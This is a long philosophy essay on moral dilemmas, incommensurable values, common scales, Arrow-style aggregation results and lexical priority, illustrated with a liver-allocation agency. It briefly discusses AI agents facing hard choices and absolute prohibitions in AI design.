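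Ruth Barcan Marcus's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) argues that a moral code can allow dilemmas without being incoherent, which answers a possible objection to Williams's argument. Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Greenspan (1983) discusses Marcus's example of a doctor with two patients who need attention equally, who ought to save each but cannot save both. In a world where patients never fell ill at the same moment, the doctor could always obey the rule to save them. The rule is therefore consistent, and the doctor's conflict is a result of bad luck.

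This is a low standard of consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence lawyer who must keep a client's secrets but must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. Knowing that the two duties never clash in a world without perjury doesn't help the lawyer. Marcus's definition does suggest where to find a remedy, though. If the clash comes from circumstances, people may be able to make it rarer by changing those circumstances, for instance by having two doctors on duty.

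A deontologist cannot prevent all such clashes by ranking duties, because the same duty can support two incompatible options. The most discussed example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. Her duty to protect her children gives her a reason to save her son and an apparently equal reason to save her daughter, so ranking that duty above or below others cannot settle her choice.

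The example is better evidence about guilt than about how to decide what to do. If the reasons for saving each child are exactly equal, then Sophie may save either one, horrible as that is. In a deep value conflict like the liver agency's, the two sides differ in kind, and the small improvement argument suggests that they are not equal. A theory with a rule for ties could therefore handle Sophie's case and still not tell the agency what to do.

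### A duty to do one or the other

Opponents of dilemmas have such a rule. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that some conflicts are insoluble but denies that they leave anyone with two duties. The agent starts with two prima facie obligations, W. D. Ross's term for obligations that hold unless something weightier opposes them. When neither outweighs the other, the agent's only obligation, all things considered, is to satisfy one or the other. This blocks the proofs at the start, because "I ought to do *a* or *b*" does not imply "I ought to do *a*", and I can do one of the two.

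The proposal matches what most people think about ordinary cases. If two swimmers are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, hardly anyone believes the rescuer does wrong by saving either. It also gives Sophie some guidance, since it forbids her to let both children die by refusing to choose.

Still, it fits Sophie's case less well than the swimmers', because giving up either child to be killed seems forbidden, and so does refusing to choose. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes situations in which more than one act is obligatory from those in which no act is permissible, and argues that the conceptual case against the former is much stronger. The two proofs show why. If all three of Sophie's options are forbidden and none is required, the second proof does not apply to her. The first still applies in a modified form, but only if duties combine, so that her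 three prohibitions form a duty she cannot fulfil. Williams rejected agglomeration, so he could accept this kind of dilemma without contradiction.

Brink's view also needs an explanation of the residue, which McConnell supplies by distinguishing regret from remorse. Regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost or something bad has happened, even if nobody could have avoided it. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain but not believe the operation was wrong. Williams later gave regret a very wide scope. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* quotes his suggestion that its central thought is something like "how much better if it had been otherwise", which people can think about events that were nobody's fault.

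Remorse and guilt differ from regret because, on the usual account, they involve the belief that one has done wrong. So anyone who insists that Sophie should feel remorse, and not just terrible regret, has already assumed that she did wrong, and McConnell concludes that the argument from residue begs the question. Nair replies that this objection depends on there being no other way to tell guilt from regret. If guilt has a distinctive character, we might recognise it in Sophie first and infer the wrongdoing from it.

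However, we cannot safely infer from guilt that someone did wrong, because guilt can seem fitting even when they did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who is driving carefully when a boy on a sledge slides under his car and dies. Bill is not to blame, but he feels something very like guilt, and most people would find it chilling if he announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about. Apologies do not prove wrongdoing either. A person who breaks a trivial promise to help someone in need did the right thing and still owes the other person some explanation.

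Sayre-McCord goes further and argues that accepting dilemmas is unjust to Sophie, because it treats a victim as a wrongdoer. For any moral theory that allows dilemmas but also recognises that it is unfair to demand the impossible, one can construct a "fairer counterpart" that differs only in requiring *a* or *b* wherever the original requires both. The counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards, and nothing seems to count against it, so nobody has reason to prefer the theory with dilemmas.

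One objection is that a set of moral principles may be better than another without being a more accurate account of what morality requires. If lawyers find that their country's law would be fairer without a certain statute, they have a reason to repeal it but no reason to deny that it exists. Sayre-McCord answers that morality differs from law in this respect, because learning that one set of principles is morally better than another is evidence that it states what morality requires. That is plausible if moral principles owe their authority to being fair to the people they bind. Someone who thinks moral requirements hold whether or not they are fair will regard the unfairness as part of Sophie's tragedy.

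### What follows for the agent

Suppose the liver agency has, at least at first sight, a duty to save as many lives as it can and a duty to give patients equal access. The positions have different implications for the agency.

| Position | What it rejects | Consequence for the liver agency |
|---|---|---|
| Kant, McConnell | That both duties are real | Only one of the duties is real, but the agency still has to find out which |
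| Brink | That both duties are real | If neither duty outweighs the other, the agency must adopt A or B, and may adopt either |
| Williams, van Fraassen | That duties combine | It ought to adopt A, and it ought to adopt B |
| Lemmon, Trigg | That "ought" implies "can" | It ought to adopt both, which is impossible |

Kant's position implies that the agency can do its duty but does not identify the duty. Brink's gives it a shortlist, and a shortlist with reasons is a form of guidance by the standard set out earlier. But the agency may rely on that shortlist only if it has already established that neither consideration outweighs the other, and the rule for insoluble conflicts does not help it establish that. If saving four lives does outweigh a gap eight points smaller, adopting B would be wrong.

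Those who accept dilemmas can explain why the agency might owe something to the patients who lose out. If it adopts A, it could apologise to patients in the worst-served region and pay for them to travel to hospitals elsewhere. But this does not help the agency choose, because it applies only after the choice is made.

McConnell makes a similar argument against dilemmas. People in hard cases ask for advice, and afterwards they wonder whether they did the right thing. If they were in a real dilemma, the adviser could only tell them that they ought to do each of two incompatible things, which they knew already. A defender of dilemmas can answer that people ask because they cannot tell whether the dilemma is real or whether one duty outweighs the other. McConnell replies that if nobody can ever tell, nobody has grounds for believing that any particular dilemma is real.

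This reply proves less than McConnell wants. One can have general reasons to expect that some conflicts have no answer without being able to identify them, just as one can be sure that a long book contains a misprint before finding it. The demand for a test is also a problem for Brink, who has to distinguish insoluble conflicts from merely difficult ones. McConnell's explanation of advice-seeking also assumes that there is one thing the agent ought to do and that the agent doesn't know what it is, but in a deep value conflict, whether there is one such thing is in dispute.

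### Dilemmas in consequentialist form

Traditional consequentialism does not allow for moral dilemmas. If one option has the best outcome, it is required, and if several tie for best, each is permissible. But some philosophers try to construct, for every plausible moral theory, a version of consequentialism that agrees with it about which acts are required, permitted and forbidden. Suikkanen finds five ways to do this for theories that contain dilemmas.

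The argument for dilemmas that is closest to deep value conflict drops the assumption that all outcomes are comparable. Suppose an option is permissible only if its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's. When two outcomes are incomparable and no other outcome is better than either, neither option meets this condition, so both are forbidden. But this reasoning also produces dilemmas where nobody sees any. Imagine you promise to meet a friend at a café, and a demon then threatens her with twenty years of excruciating pain if you turn up. If keeping promises and preventing pain were always incomparable, you would do wrong by staying away.

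The other methods misfire in similar ways:

- **A minimum standard.** Every option is forbidden if no outcome is good enough. Suppose that releasing a button will break one person's arm, while holding it down will kill five billion people. Both outcomes fall below any standard that normally forbids breaking arms, so releasing the button would be wrong.
- **Two rankings.** An option is permissible only if it comes first on both. If the rankings reflect what is good for different people, then buying soap is a dilemma, because each brand's makers do better when customers choose theirs.
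- **A ranking that depends on what the agent does.** Suppose that only the preferences of actual people count, and that a couple want a child who would strongly prefer not to exist. If they have the child, not having it would have been better, and if they don't, having it would have been better. But David's choice of whom to call does not change who exists or what they want, so his case would not count as a dilemma.
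- **Impossible options.** If David's options include calling both people at once, then each call he can actually make is worse than an alternative. But there is almost always something impossible that would have been better.

Consequentialists can correct these results by adjusting their assumptions until dilemmas appear only where common sense finds them. Suikkanen objects that the adjusted assumptions then have little support beyond their fit with common sense. This lack of support counts against believing in dilemmas if theories that agree on every verdict are the same theory and we have no independent reason to believe in dilemmas. If either condition fails, the translation into consequentialist terms shows little about whether dilemmas exist.

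Suikkanen also considers a more refined version, which uses a range of admissible trade-off rates and permits an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative at every rate in the range. In the liver case, suppose closing the gap by one point is worth between 0.3 and 0.7 lives. Policy A is better by 1.6 lives at the lowest rate, and policy B is better by the same amount at the highest. Neither policy is at least as good as the other at every rate, so both are forbidden. The demon's threat causes no difficulty, because no sensible rate would make one meeting at a café worth twenty years of agony. But somebody must still decide which rates are admissible, and Suikkanen suspects that people would do so by consulting their intuitions about dilemmas.

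Even with the range of admissible rates fixed, whether the agency faces a dilemma depends on the rule for which acts are permissible. James Dreier, who defends translating moral theories into consequentialism, says of two unranked acts that it is "hard to see why that means neither ought to be performed". A consequentialist could instead permit any option that no alternative beats at every admissible rate. The agency could then adopt either policy, much as on Brink's view. The same incomplete ranking thus yields a dilemma under one rule and a free choice under the other, and the agency has no reason to prefer A to B under either rule.

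## Measuring all values on one scale

The agency would have a reason to prefer one of the policies if it could complete its ranking. The most ambitious way to do this is to measure every value on a single cardinal scale, add up each policy's score and adopt the policy with the highest total. Cost-benefit analysts do something similar when they convert lives, journey times and clean air into money. The agency could instead use lives as the unit, provided it can say how many lives a one-point reduction in the gap is worth.

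John Finnis, Michael Stocker and David Wiggins argue that consequentialists need such a scale, because an agent cannot maximise value without a common unit to measure it in. Chang disagrees, and a ranking is enough when outcomes are certain. A cardinal scale is more useful when outcomes are uncertain, because the agency must then judge whether a small chance of a large gain is worth a likely loss. It also helps an agency that wants its many decisions to be consistent.

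### The case for stating a rate

People and governments trade values off whether or not they admit it. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, asks when a government has spent enough on trying to save sailors trapped in a sunken submarine, and how a car maker should compare two designs if one saves $100 million but makes deaths more likely. Somebody has to answer such questions, and a government that ends the rescue while it still has money gives up some chance of saving the sailors so that it can pay for other things.

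Defenders of a common scale argue that refusing to state a rate only hides it. If the liver agency adopts policy A because it thinks A is better, it has in effect judged that closing the gap by one point is worth less than half a life. Once it publishes that figure, patients can object to it and anyone can check whether the agency follows it.

Applying the same rate across programmes can save lives. Suppose the agency also allocates kidneys, and has given up eight lives a year there to narrow the gap in access by eight points. In the liver programme it adopts A, refusing to give up four lives a year for the same reduction. If it reversed both decisions, it would save four more lives a year, and the two gaps would still add up to the same total. An agency that applied one rate to both programmes would not make this pair of decisions.

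The example assumes that a point matters equally in both programmes, which may be false if one gap is already much wider. It is also a better argument for having a rate than for any particular rate. An agency can avoid this sort of waste by picking a figure and sticking to it, even if the figure doesn't match what equal access is really worth.

### Griffin and Regan

James Griffin is often cited in defence of comparing values widely. In *Well-Being* (1986), he argued that a pluralist about values can still measure them on a common scale, because the scale does not require one ultimate value, such as pleasure, that all the others serve. Someone can ask whether a life with deep friendships or one with great achievements would be more valuable to live without assuming that friendship and achievement are both means to a third thing.

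According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin held that some options are only roughly equal, meaning that neither is worse, but a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. He also described "discontinuity", where enough of one value outranks any amount of another. According to the encyclopedia, discontinuity is compatible with cardinal measurement, since an option that is always better may still be better by a definite amount. Rough equality is harder to reconcile with an exact score, because no single trade-off rate describes how two roughly equal options compare.

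Donald Regan took a stricter view, arguing in Chang's 1997 collection that, of any two items, either one is better or they are equally good. He rejected Griffin's rough equality. His general outlook comes from the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that "good" names a simple property that the natural sciences do not describe. In *How to Be a Moorean* (2003), Regan tries to show how a philosophically informed person could still believe this. If knowledge and friendship share the property of goodness, one might expect that either one has more of it or they have it equally.

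This is an expectation, not a proof, because things can share a property without there being a complete ranking of how much of it they have. For example, someone can think that Mozart and Michelangelo were both creative and that neither was more creative than the other. Regan's thesis also concerns only the ranking, so even if he was right, it would not follow that anyone can say how much better one option is than another.

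### From a ranking to a number

A representation theorem gives the conditions under which numbers can represent a ranking, so that a better option gets a higher number and equally good options get the same one. For a finite list of options, the ranking only has to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if any option that equals or beats Y also equals or beats everything that Y equals or beats. Each option's score can then be the number of options it is at least as good as.

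With infinitely many options, the standard theorem adds a condition of continuity. Roughly, if X is better than Y, options that differ very slightly from them must compare in the same way. Suppose the agency ranked policies by lives saved, using the gap only to break ties, and that the number of lives was an average that could take any value. No single scale could represent this ranking, because each number of lives would need its own stretch of the number line to fit policies with different gaps, and the line cannot contain that many separate stretches. If the agency counted only whole lives, it could represent the ranking, for instance by subtracting one two-hundredth of the gap from the lives saved. The gap is never more than 100 points, so this subtracts at most half a life.

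These numbers are only ordinal. If the agency ranks three policies, it can score them 3, 2 and 1 or 900, 2 and 1, and the sizes of the differences mean nothing. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed how to get a cardinal scale by ranking lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The ranking has to meet these conditions, or axioms:

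- It is complete and transitive, for lotteries as well as for certain outcomes.
- It is continuous: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, there is some lottery between X and Z that is exactly as good as Y for certain.
- It is independent: if X is better than Y, then a lottery that offers some chance of X is better than the same lottery with Y in X's place.

Suppose the scale assigns 1 to policy D, which saves 110 lives with a 2-point gap, and 0 to the earlier policy C, which saves 60 lives with a 3-point gap. Policy A's score is the probability of D at which the agency judges a gamble between D and C exactly as good as having A for certain. If A's score is 0.8 and policy B's, found the same way, is 0.75, then A is better than B by 0.05, and D is better than A by 0.2, or four times as much. Choosing other policies as the fixed points would change the scores but not that ratio, just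 as the ratio between two temperature differences is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

An agent who ranks lotteries this way prefers the one with the highest expected score, which is the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this approach, expected utility theory, as the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty outside ethics, but says several features of moral decisions make it hard to apply straightforwardly.

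The theorem helps little with a deep value conflict, because its first axiom assumes that the ranking is already complete. An official who cannot compare A with B is unlikely to know whether the right probability for A is 0.8 or 0.7. What the scores measure is also debatable. An official might ask for a high probability of D because A is nearly as good as D, or because gambling with patients' lives seems wrong. Only the first reason would be a judgement about how good the policies are.

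### Weighted sums

To write a cardinal score as a sum of separate amounts for lives and for access, the agency has to assume that how much each value contributes does not depend on how much of the others is present. This assumption can be false, and a cardinal score does not require it. If a policy saved nobody, there would be no point in making access to it more equal. The gap in access might also matter less if people in the worst-served region had agreed to it in exchange for a new cancer hospital. The rate at which lives trade off against access would then depend on a further value, consent.

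Using a constant weight also requires assuming that each point of the gap is worth the same number of lives, so that reducing the gap from 40 points to 39 matters exactly as much as reducing it from 4 to 3. If the agency accepts all this, it can score each policy as the number of lives saved minus *w* times the gap, where *w* is the trade-off rate in lives per point, written *r* earlier.

| Value of *w* | Score of policy A | Score of policy B | Better policy |
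|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | A |
| 0.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 91.6 | 93.2 | B |

The threshold is again half a life per point. The agency knows everything else in the formula, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing *w*.

Giving the two values equal weight would not be a neutral solution, because the ranking depends on the units. If *w* is 1, A scores 88 and B scores 92. But if the agency records the gap in tens of points, so that A's gap is 1.2 and B's is 0.4, and keeps *w* at 1, A scores 98.8 and B scores 95.6. A weight has meaning only together with the units, so "equal weight" alone does not determine how many lives a point is worth.

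The philosopher Susan Hurley described a theory in which the weights depend on the circumstances. The best state of affairs is usually the one with the greatest total welfare, but equality matters more when someone would otherwise fall below a minimum level of resources. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) suggests that such a theory should list the number of people below the minimum as a separate value. This seems a reasonable way to repair an incomplete formula, but it gives the agency another weight to choose.

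### Where the weights come from

The most obvious problem with a single scale is that the weights come from outside the theory. The instruction to bring about the best outcome does not supply them, and neither does the weighted-sum formula, because infinitely many rules have that form. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, make the same point about words such as "healthy" and "good", which depend on several dimensions.

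*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes a real case like the agency's, in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records to simulate hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. Some of these rules already rank patients by a single number, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each rule, and eliminated any rule that did worse than another on some measures and no better on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

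One reply is that the agency may not need an exact rate. If one official thinks a point is worth 0.6 lives and another thinks it is worth 2, they disagree about how much access matters but agree that B is better. Writing down the formula lets them see which disagreements affect the decision. Here, they only have to settle whether *w* is above or below 0.5.

The agency could also try to work out *w* from comparisons that nearly everyone finds easy. The earlier judgement that saving 150 lives with a 12-point gap is better than B implies that *w* is less than 6.75. A policy that saved 97 lives with a 64-point gap would clearly be worse than B, which implies that *w* is more than one sixtieth. But 0.5 lies well inside that range, and to narrow it enough to choose between A and B, the agency would need judgements about cases almost as hard as the original one. This would be true even if, as some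 philosophers think, there is a true rate that nobody knows.

Wang argues that an artificial agent designed to optimise cannot recognise that it faces a hard choice, which Wang calls the Identification Problem. The planning software of a self-driving car typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and so on, using weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios. Such a single objective function presupposes a complete ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A program can instead list the Pareto-optimal options, those that no other option beats on one value without doing worse on another. But the list does not show how its options compare. Three apples and four oranges can be on it together with one apple and seven oranges, whether the two bundles are equally good, incommensurable, or one is better. Wang's tentative remedy is to give the agent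 several sets of permissible weights and have it report a hard choice when they rank the options differently. A small improvement to one option would break a tie but need not make the rankings match, so the agent would not mistake a hard choice for a tie. As with Suikkanen's range of admissible rates, somebody must still decide which weights are permissible.

### When each value only gives a ranking

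So far the agency has had exact figures for lives and access, but for many values nobody has such figures. A city choosing a design for a public library may agree that one design is more beautiful and another more convenient, without being able to say by how much. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow seems to show that no method can combine rankings like these into a sensible overall ranking unless one value always overrides the others.

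Arrow's theorem is about combining people's preferences into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes how philosophers and engineers have applied it to other problems by replacing people with criteria. The overall ranking must be complete and transitive. The method for producing it must work for any combination of rankings, and it must put X above Y if every criterion does. How X and Y compare overall must depend only on how each criterion ranks those two. If there are at least three options, a method can meet all these conditions only if one criterion is a "dictator", meaning that whenever it puts one option above another, the overall ranking does too.

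A simplified version of the argument uses two values. Suppose the liver agency knows only which policy does better on each value and wants a method that treats all policies alike.

1. Lives favour A and access favours B. The agency would have exactly the same information if A saved 100 lives and B saved 10, so its method must give the same verdict in every conflict of this kind: lives always win, access always wins, or the policies always tie.
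2. Suppose they always tie. Take a policy A* that saves 101 lives with an 11-point gap. It conflicts with B in the same way as A does, so A and A* both tie with B and must therefore be equally good.
3. But A* is better than A on both values, so they are not equally good, and conflicts cannot always end in a tie.
4. Therefore one of the two values always wins.

The second and third steps resemble the small improvement argument, which concludes that A and B are incommensurable. Here the completeness requirement rules out that conclusion, leaving rule by one value as the only possibility.

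An agency could escape by giving up one of the conditions. It could count one policy as at least as good as another only if the first does at least as well on every value, and leave all other pairs unranked. But then it could not even prefer B to C, a comparison that hardly anyone finds difficult. Or it could compare policies in pairs and prefer the one that does better on more values. With three values, these preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three policies rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on lives; Y, Z, X on access; and Z, X, Y on cost. Then X does better than Y on two of the three values, Y does better than Z on two, and Z does better than X on two.

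The best way to avoid the theorem's result is to use more information than the separate rankings contain. Measuring each value on its own cardinal scale is not enough, as the economist Amartya Sen showed for people's preferences. The liver agency must at least be able to compare differences across values, such as a difference of four lives with a difference of eight points, and the trade-off rate lets it do so. The theorem therefore does not rule out a common scale, but it shows that the agency cannot derive one from the separate rankings alone.

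A multiplicative rule is another option when every value has a natural zero and no negative amounts, as length and weight do. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain that one can then raise each amount to some power and multiply the results without comparing their units. The liver agency might multiply the number of lives saved by (100 − gap)^*c*. Policy B then scores higher if *c* is above about 0.47, and Policy A scores higher if it is below. The powers act as weights, and the agency has just as little basis for choosing them.

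### Values measured in different ways

Hedden and Nebel consider concepts whose dimensions differ in how precisely we can measure them. They suggest, for example, that a person's welfare might depend on pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences and the contemplation of beauty. Perhaps one pleasure can be twice as great as another. Preference satisfaction might be like temperature in Celsius, where we can compare differences but not ratios, and the contemplation of beauty might only allow a ranking. Ignoring the extra information about pleasure would waste it, and inventing numbers for beauty would be arbitrary.

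A theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya makes the problem worse. It applies when the dimensions fall into groups that cannot be compared with one another. Suppose the overall ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, depends only on the levels of the dimensions, and prefers whatever is better on all of them. Suppose also that rescaling one group's numbers in any way its type of scale allows never changes the ranking. Then a single group determines the whole ranking, and the others do not break ties. If each group contains only one value, a single value decides the ranking. Christian List proved a related result for cases where the agency must combine several people's preferences as well as several dimensions. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* (List 2002) describes the threat that one person will dictate the outcome or that one dimension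 will dominate.

Hurley objected to using such theorems in ethics because they require a method that works for every possible combination of rankings. Voters can change how they rank the same options, but there is only one way to rank those options by a given moral value. If two policies stay exactly as they are, for example, so does their ranking by equality. Hedden and Nebel reply that we may not know that ranking in advance, and that a policy can remain the same policy while its effects differ. They also show that a similar theorem holds with a fixed set of facts, provided there are enough varied options.

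Their own solution is to reject the condition about rescaling, because it treats a change of units in the same way as a change in the facts. In the liver case, B beats A by 1.6 lives at a rate of 0.7 lives per point. If the agency counted in half-lives instead, A would score 200 and B 192, the rate would become 1.4 half-lives per point, and B would still win. But if the policies really saved 200 and 192 lives, with the same gap in points and still at 0.7 lives per point, A would win by 2.4 lives. A sensible ranking should ignore the change of units and may well respond to the additional survivors. The theorem's condition treats both cases alike because the numbers are 200 and 192 in each.

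This reply seems to succeed. It lets values of different kinds contribute to an overall ranking without any dominating. However, Hedden and Nebel defend only the possibility of such rankings and do not say which one is correct for any concept. They regard the many remaining methods as an advantage, because different concepts may call for different ones. But an agency that needs a verdict on two policies still faces the original difficulty, because it has many methods to choose from.

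### Friendship and money

Joseph Raz argues that refusing to put a price on some relationships is part of what makes them the relationships they are. Chang explains his argument with an example in which an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. According to Raz, a real friend would refuse and would be indignant at the suggestion that she might accept. Someone who lacked these responses would have some other kind of relationship with Eve, not a friendship.

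Raz then argues that the refusal must rest on a belief that friendship and money are incomparable. It cannot rest on a belief that the money is worth more, or that the two are worth the same. He thinks it cannot rest on a belief that the friendship is worth more either, because anyone who believed that should be willing to buy a friendship at the right price, and friends are not willing to do that. Raz concludes that believing the two are incomparable is part of what makes someone capable of friendship, and that for friends they really are incomparable. On this view, a person who says that money matters more to him than friends is not mistaken, but he is incapable of having friends.

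Chang objects that someone can judge a friendship to be worth more than one dollar without ceasing to be a friend. She also imagines someone considering for the first time whether friendship and money are comparable. It is hard to believe that concluding they are would show that none of this person's past relationships were friendships. Being willing to sell a friend for a dollar would show that, but Raz's argument requires the belief in incomparability to matter as well, and these examples suggest that it does not.

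Raz accepts that people may move far away from a friend to take a better-paid job. He thinks that taking cash for not seeing a friend is different because it symbolises disloyalty, whereas companionship and work are both parts of a life that people may balance in their own way. A defender of a common scale can agree and count the disloyalty against the sale. This is a fair reply, but it makes the price harder to determine. If a friendship is worth less when the friends would sell it, then agreeing to name a price can change the friendship's value.

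The argument has less force against the liver agency. Publishing a rate at which it exchanges lives for equal access does not stop its patients from being patients or its doctors from being doctors. People may still find the rate offensive, and psychologists have studied such reactions in experiments. But the agency has to choose a policy anyway, whereas a friend can send the billionaire away.

### Dignity and price

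Kantians object to a common scale for a different reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that things have a price, meaning they can be replaced by something else of equal value, while persons have a dignity that is above all price. On this view, an official who calculates how much money would make up for a death is wrong about the kind of value a person has, however large the figure.

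The distinction doesn't decide between policies A and B. Saving patients and giving them equal access are both ways of respecting persons, so neither policy sacrifices a person for a thing. The distinction would matter if the agency had to choose between saving lives and saving money. A Kantian could still complain that the formula treats a smaller gap as making up for four deaths. The agency might answer that it is comparing policies, and that calling B better doesn't imply that anything makes up for the loss of a particular patient.

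Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, discuss a problem that arises because almost everything people do involves some risk. Suppose a shop delivers a lamp by van, very slightly increasing the chance that a pedestrian will die. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom implies that if this chance is small enough, the lamp is worth the risk. A Kantian who denies that any number of lamps could be worth a life has reason to reject the axiom. But if the Kantian keeps the other axioms and always ranks a greater risk of death as worse, whatever the material benefit, then delivering the lamp is impermissible however small the added risk.

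The paper's solution is the idea of morally insignificant risk, which lets people accept material benefits that carry some risk to persons while keeping the distinction between dignity and price. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, groups it with other proposals that let strict moral theories guide action by ignoring very small chances of violating a duty. The approach matches how conscientious people behave, since hardly anyone thinks that posting a parcel disrespects the people it puts at slight risk.

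Small risks add up, however. If a delivery company makes ten million deliveries, each with a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, about ten people will probably die, even if each risk counts as insignificant. The verdict may therefore depend on whether we assess each delivery separately or the company's whole business. A fixed limit on risk would still differ from a price, because it would not allow a greater risk for a greater benefit. The limit would be the same whether the van was carrying lamps or insulin.

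## Ranking some values above all others

A fixed limit on risk is one way of refusing to trade lives for other goods. A more general way is to give life lexical priority over every less important value. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letters and use the second letters only when the first are the same. Similarly, an agency that puts lives first compares two policies by the lives they save, and considers the gap in access only if they save equally many.

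### The case for a strict order

The agency needs much less information to apply a strict order than a common scale. It only has to know which policy does better on each value, so it needs no trade-off rate and no meaningful units for measuring either value. Arrow's theorem looked like a threat because it left no way to combine separate rankings except to let one value always take priority. Supporters of lexical priority accept that result and argue about which value should take priority.

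A strict order also prevents some values from being traded away for any amount of a lesser one. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses the example of killing an innocent person to spare other people a mild headache. If every headache has the same small weight on the same scale as the death, enough headaches will outweigh it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it obvious that no number of headaches could, though Alastair Norcross has argued against this.

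Finally, an agency can announce a strict ranking in advance, which makes it harder to argue around later. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, gives a similar reason for building absolute prohibitions into artificial intelligence. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely that its goals are faulty than that the killing is justified, so its designers should rule out such acts beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a government official who finds a clever argument for an atrocity.

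Absolute prohibitions in deontology are strict orders of this kind. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Consequentialists can accept strict orders too. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. On the standard reading, Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above any amount of merely sensory ones.

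### Rawls's priority of liberty

The best-known strict order in political philosophy is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wanted to avoid leaving the balance between principles to intuition, so he gave his first principle, which grants all citizens equal basic liberties, lexical priority over his second, which governs social and economic inequalities. Taylor quotes the resulting rule in *The Priority of Liberty*, that "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". Under this rule, a government may not take the vote away from some citizens to make the economy grow faster, even if everyone would be richer.

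Rawls limited the rule to a short list of liberties, including the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, the right to hold personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. Unlimited freedom of contract is not on the list. The rule also applies only in societies where conditions allow people to exercise these liberties effectively. A very poor country might restrict some of them if that were necessary to reach such conditions. Rawls conceded that a lexical order cannot be strictly correct in general, though he thought it could be a useful approximation in special circumstances.

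Rawls's definition of a lexical order sets another limit. In the passage that Whitfield quotes in another essay called *The Priority of Liberty*, a principle has no role until those before it "are either fully met or do not apply". People must therefore be able to satisfy the first principle completely, or they will never reach the second. Rawls thought that a society could fully meet the demand for equal liberty. It could never finish maximising happiness, so if that principle came first, the later ones would never be used.

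### Putting lives or access first

"Save as many lives as possible" is also a demand that can never be fully met. Suppose the liver agency must choose between saving 100 lives with a 40-point gap in access and 99 lives with no gap. If it puts lives first, it must save the 100. One could defend this on the grounds that the hundredth patient would otherwise die. But if the agency works with estimated averages, such as 99.7 lives against 99.6, it will hardly ever find an exact tie, so it will make almost every decision as if access did not matter.

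Putting access first has worse results. The agency could close the gap entirely by ending transplants, since patients in every region would then have no chance of a liver. Under this ranking, no policy that left any gap would be better, however many lives it saved.

The agency could follow Rawls and give first priority to a requirement it can fully meet, such as saving at least 95 lives a year. Policies A and B both meet this requirement, so the agency would then compare them on access and adopt B. With a minimum of 98 lives, only A would qualify. The choice of minimum determines which policy the agency adopts, so the agency has to justify it much as it would have had to justify a trade-off rate.

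### Why one number is not enough

If the agency puts lives first, and the number of lives can take any value, each number needs its own stretch of the number line to fit policies with different gaps. The line cannot hold that many stretches, so no single scale can represent the ranking, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. If it could, we could label each number of lives with a fraction from its own stretch, since every stretch contains one, and no two numbers would share a label. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

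This doesn't make a lexical order incoherent, because a pair of numbers can represent it. The agency can write policy A as (100, −12) and policy B as (96, −4), and compare the first numbers before the second. Two numbers also work better than a single scale on which a death is infinitely bad. On such a scale, any chance of a death is infinitely bad in expectation, so a doctor choosing between a drug with a 20% chance of killing the patient and one with a 1% chance would have no reason to prefer the safer drug. With two numbers, the doctor compares the chances of death first and chooses the safer drug.

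### The problem of risk

An absolute prohibition seems to meet Rawls's condition easily, since an agent can satisfy "never kill an innocent person" by not killing anyone, but this is less clear when agents do not know exactly what they are doing. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises the problem with the following case, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but absolutely forbids you to kill anyone who endangers others by accident. You do not know whether the skier realises what he is doing.

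Huemer argues that every kind of lexical priority faces the same problem and that there are three possible answers. One is to rule out any act that has some chance of violating the prohibition. The top value then determines every choice. Almost any act has some chance of killing an innocent person, so you could not even drive a friend to the airport. Someone who agreed with Parfit about Mozart would have to give all their charitable donations to whatever was most likely to produce a masterpiece, and none to people whose lives were barely worth living.

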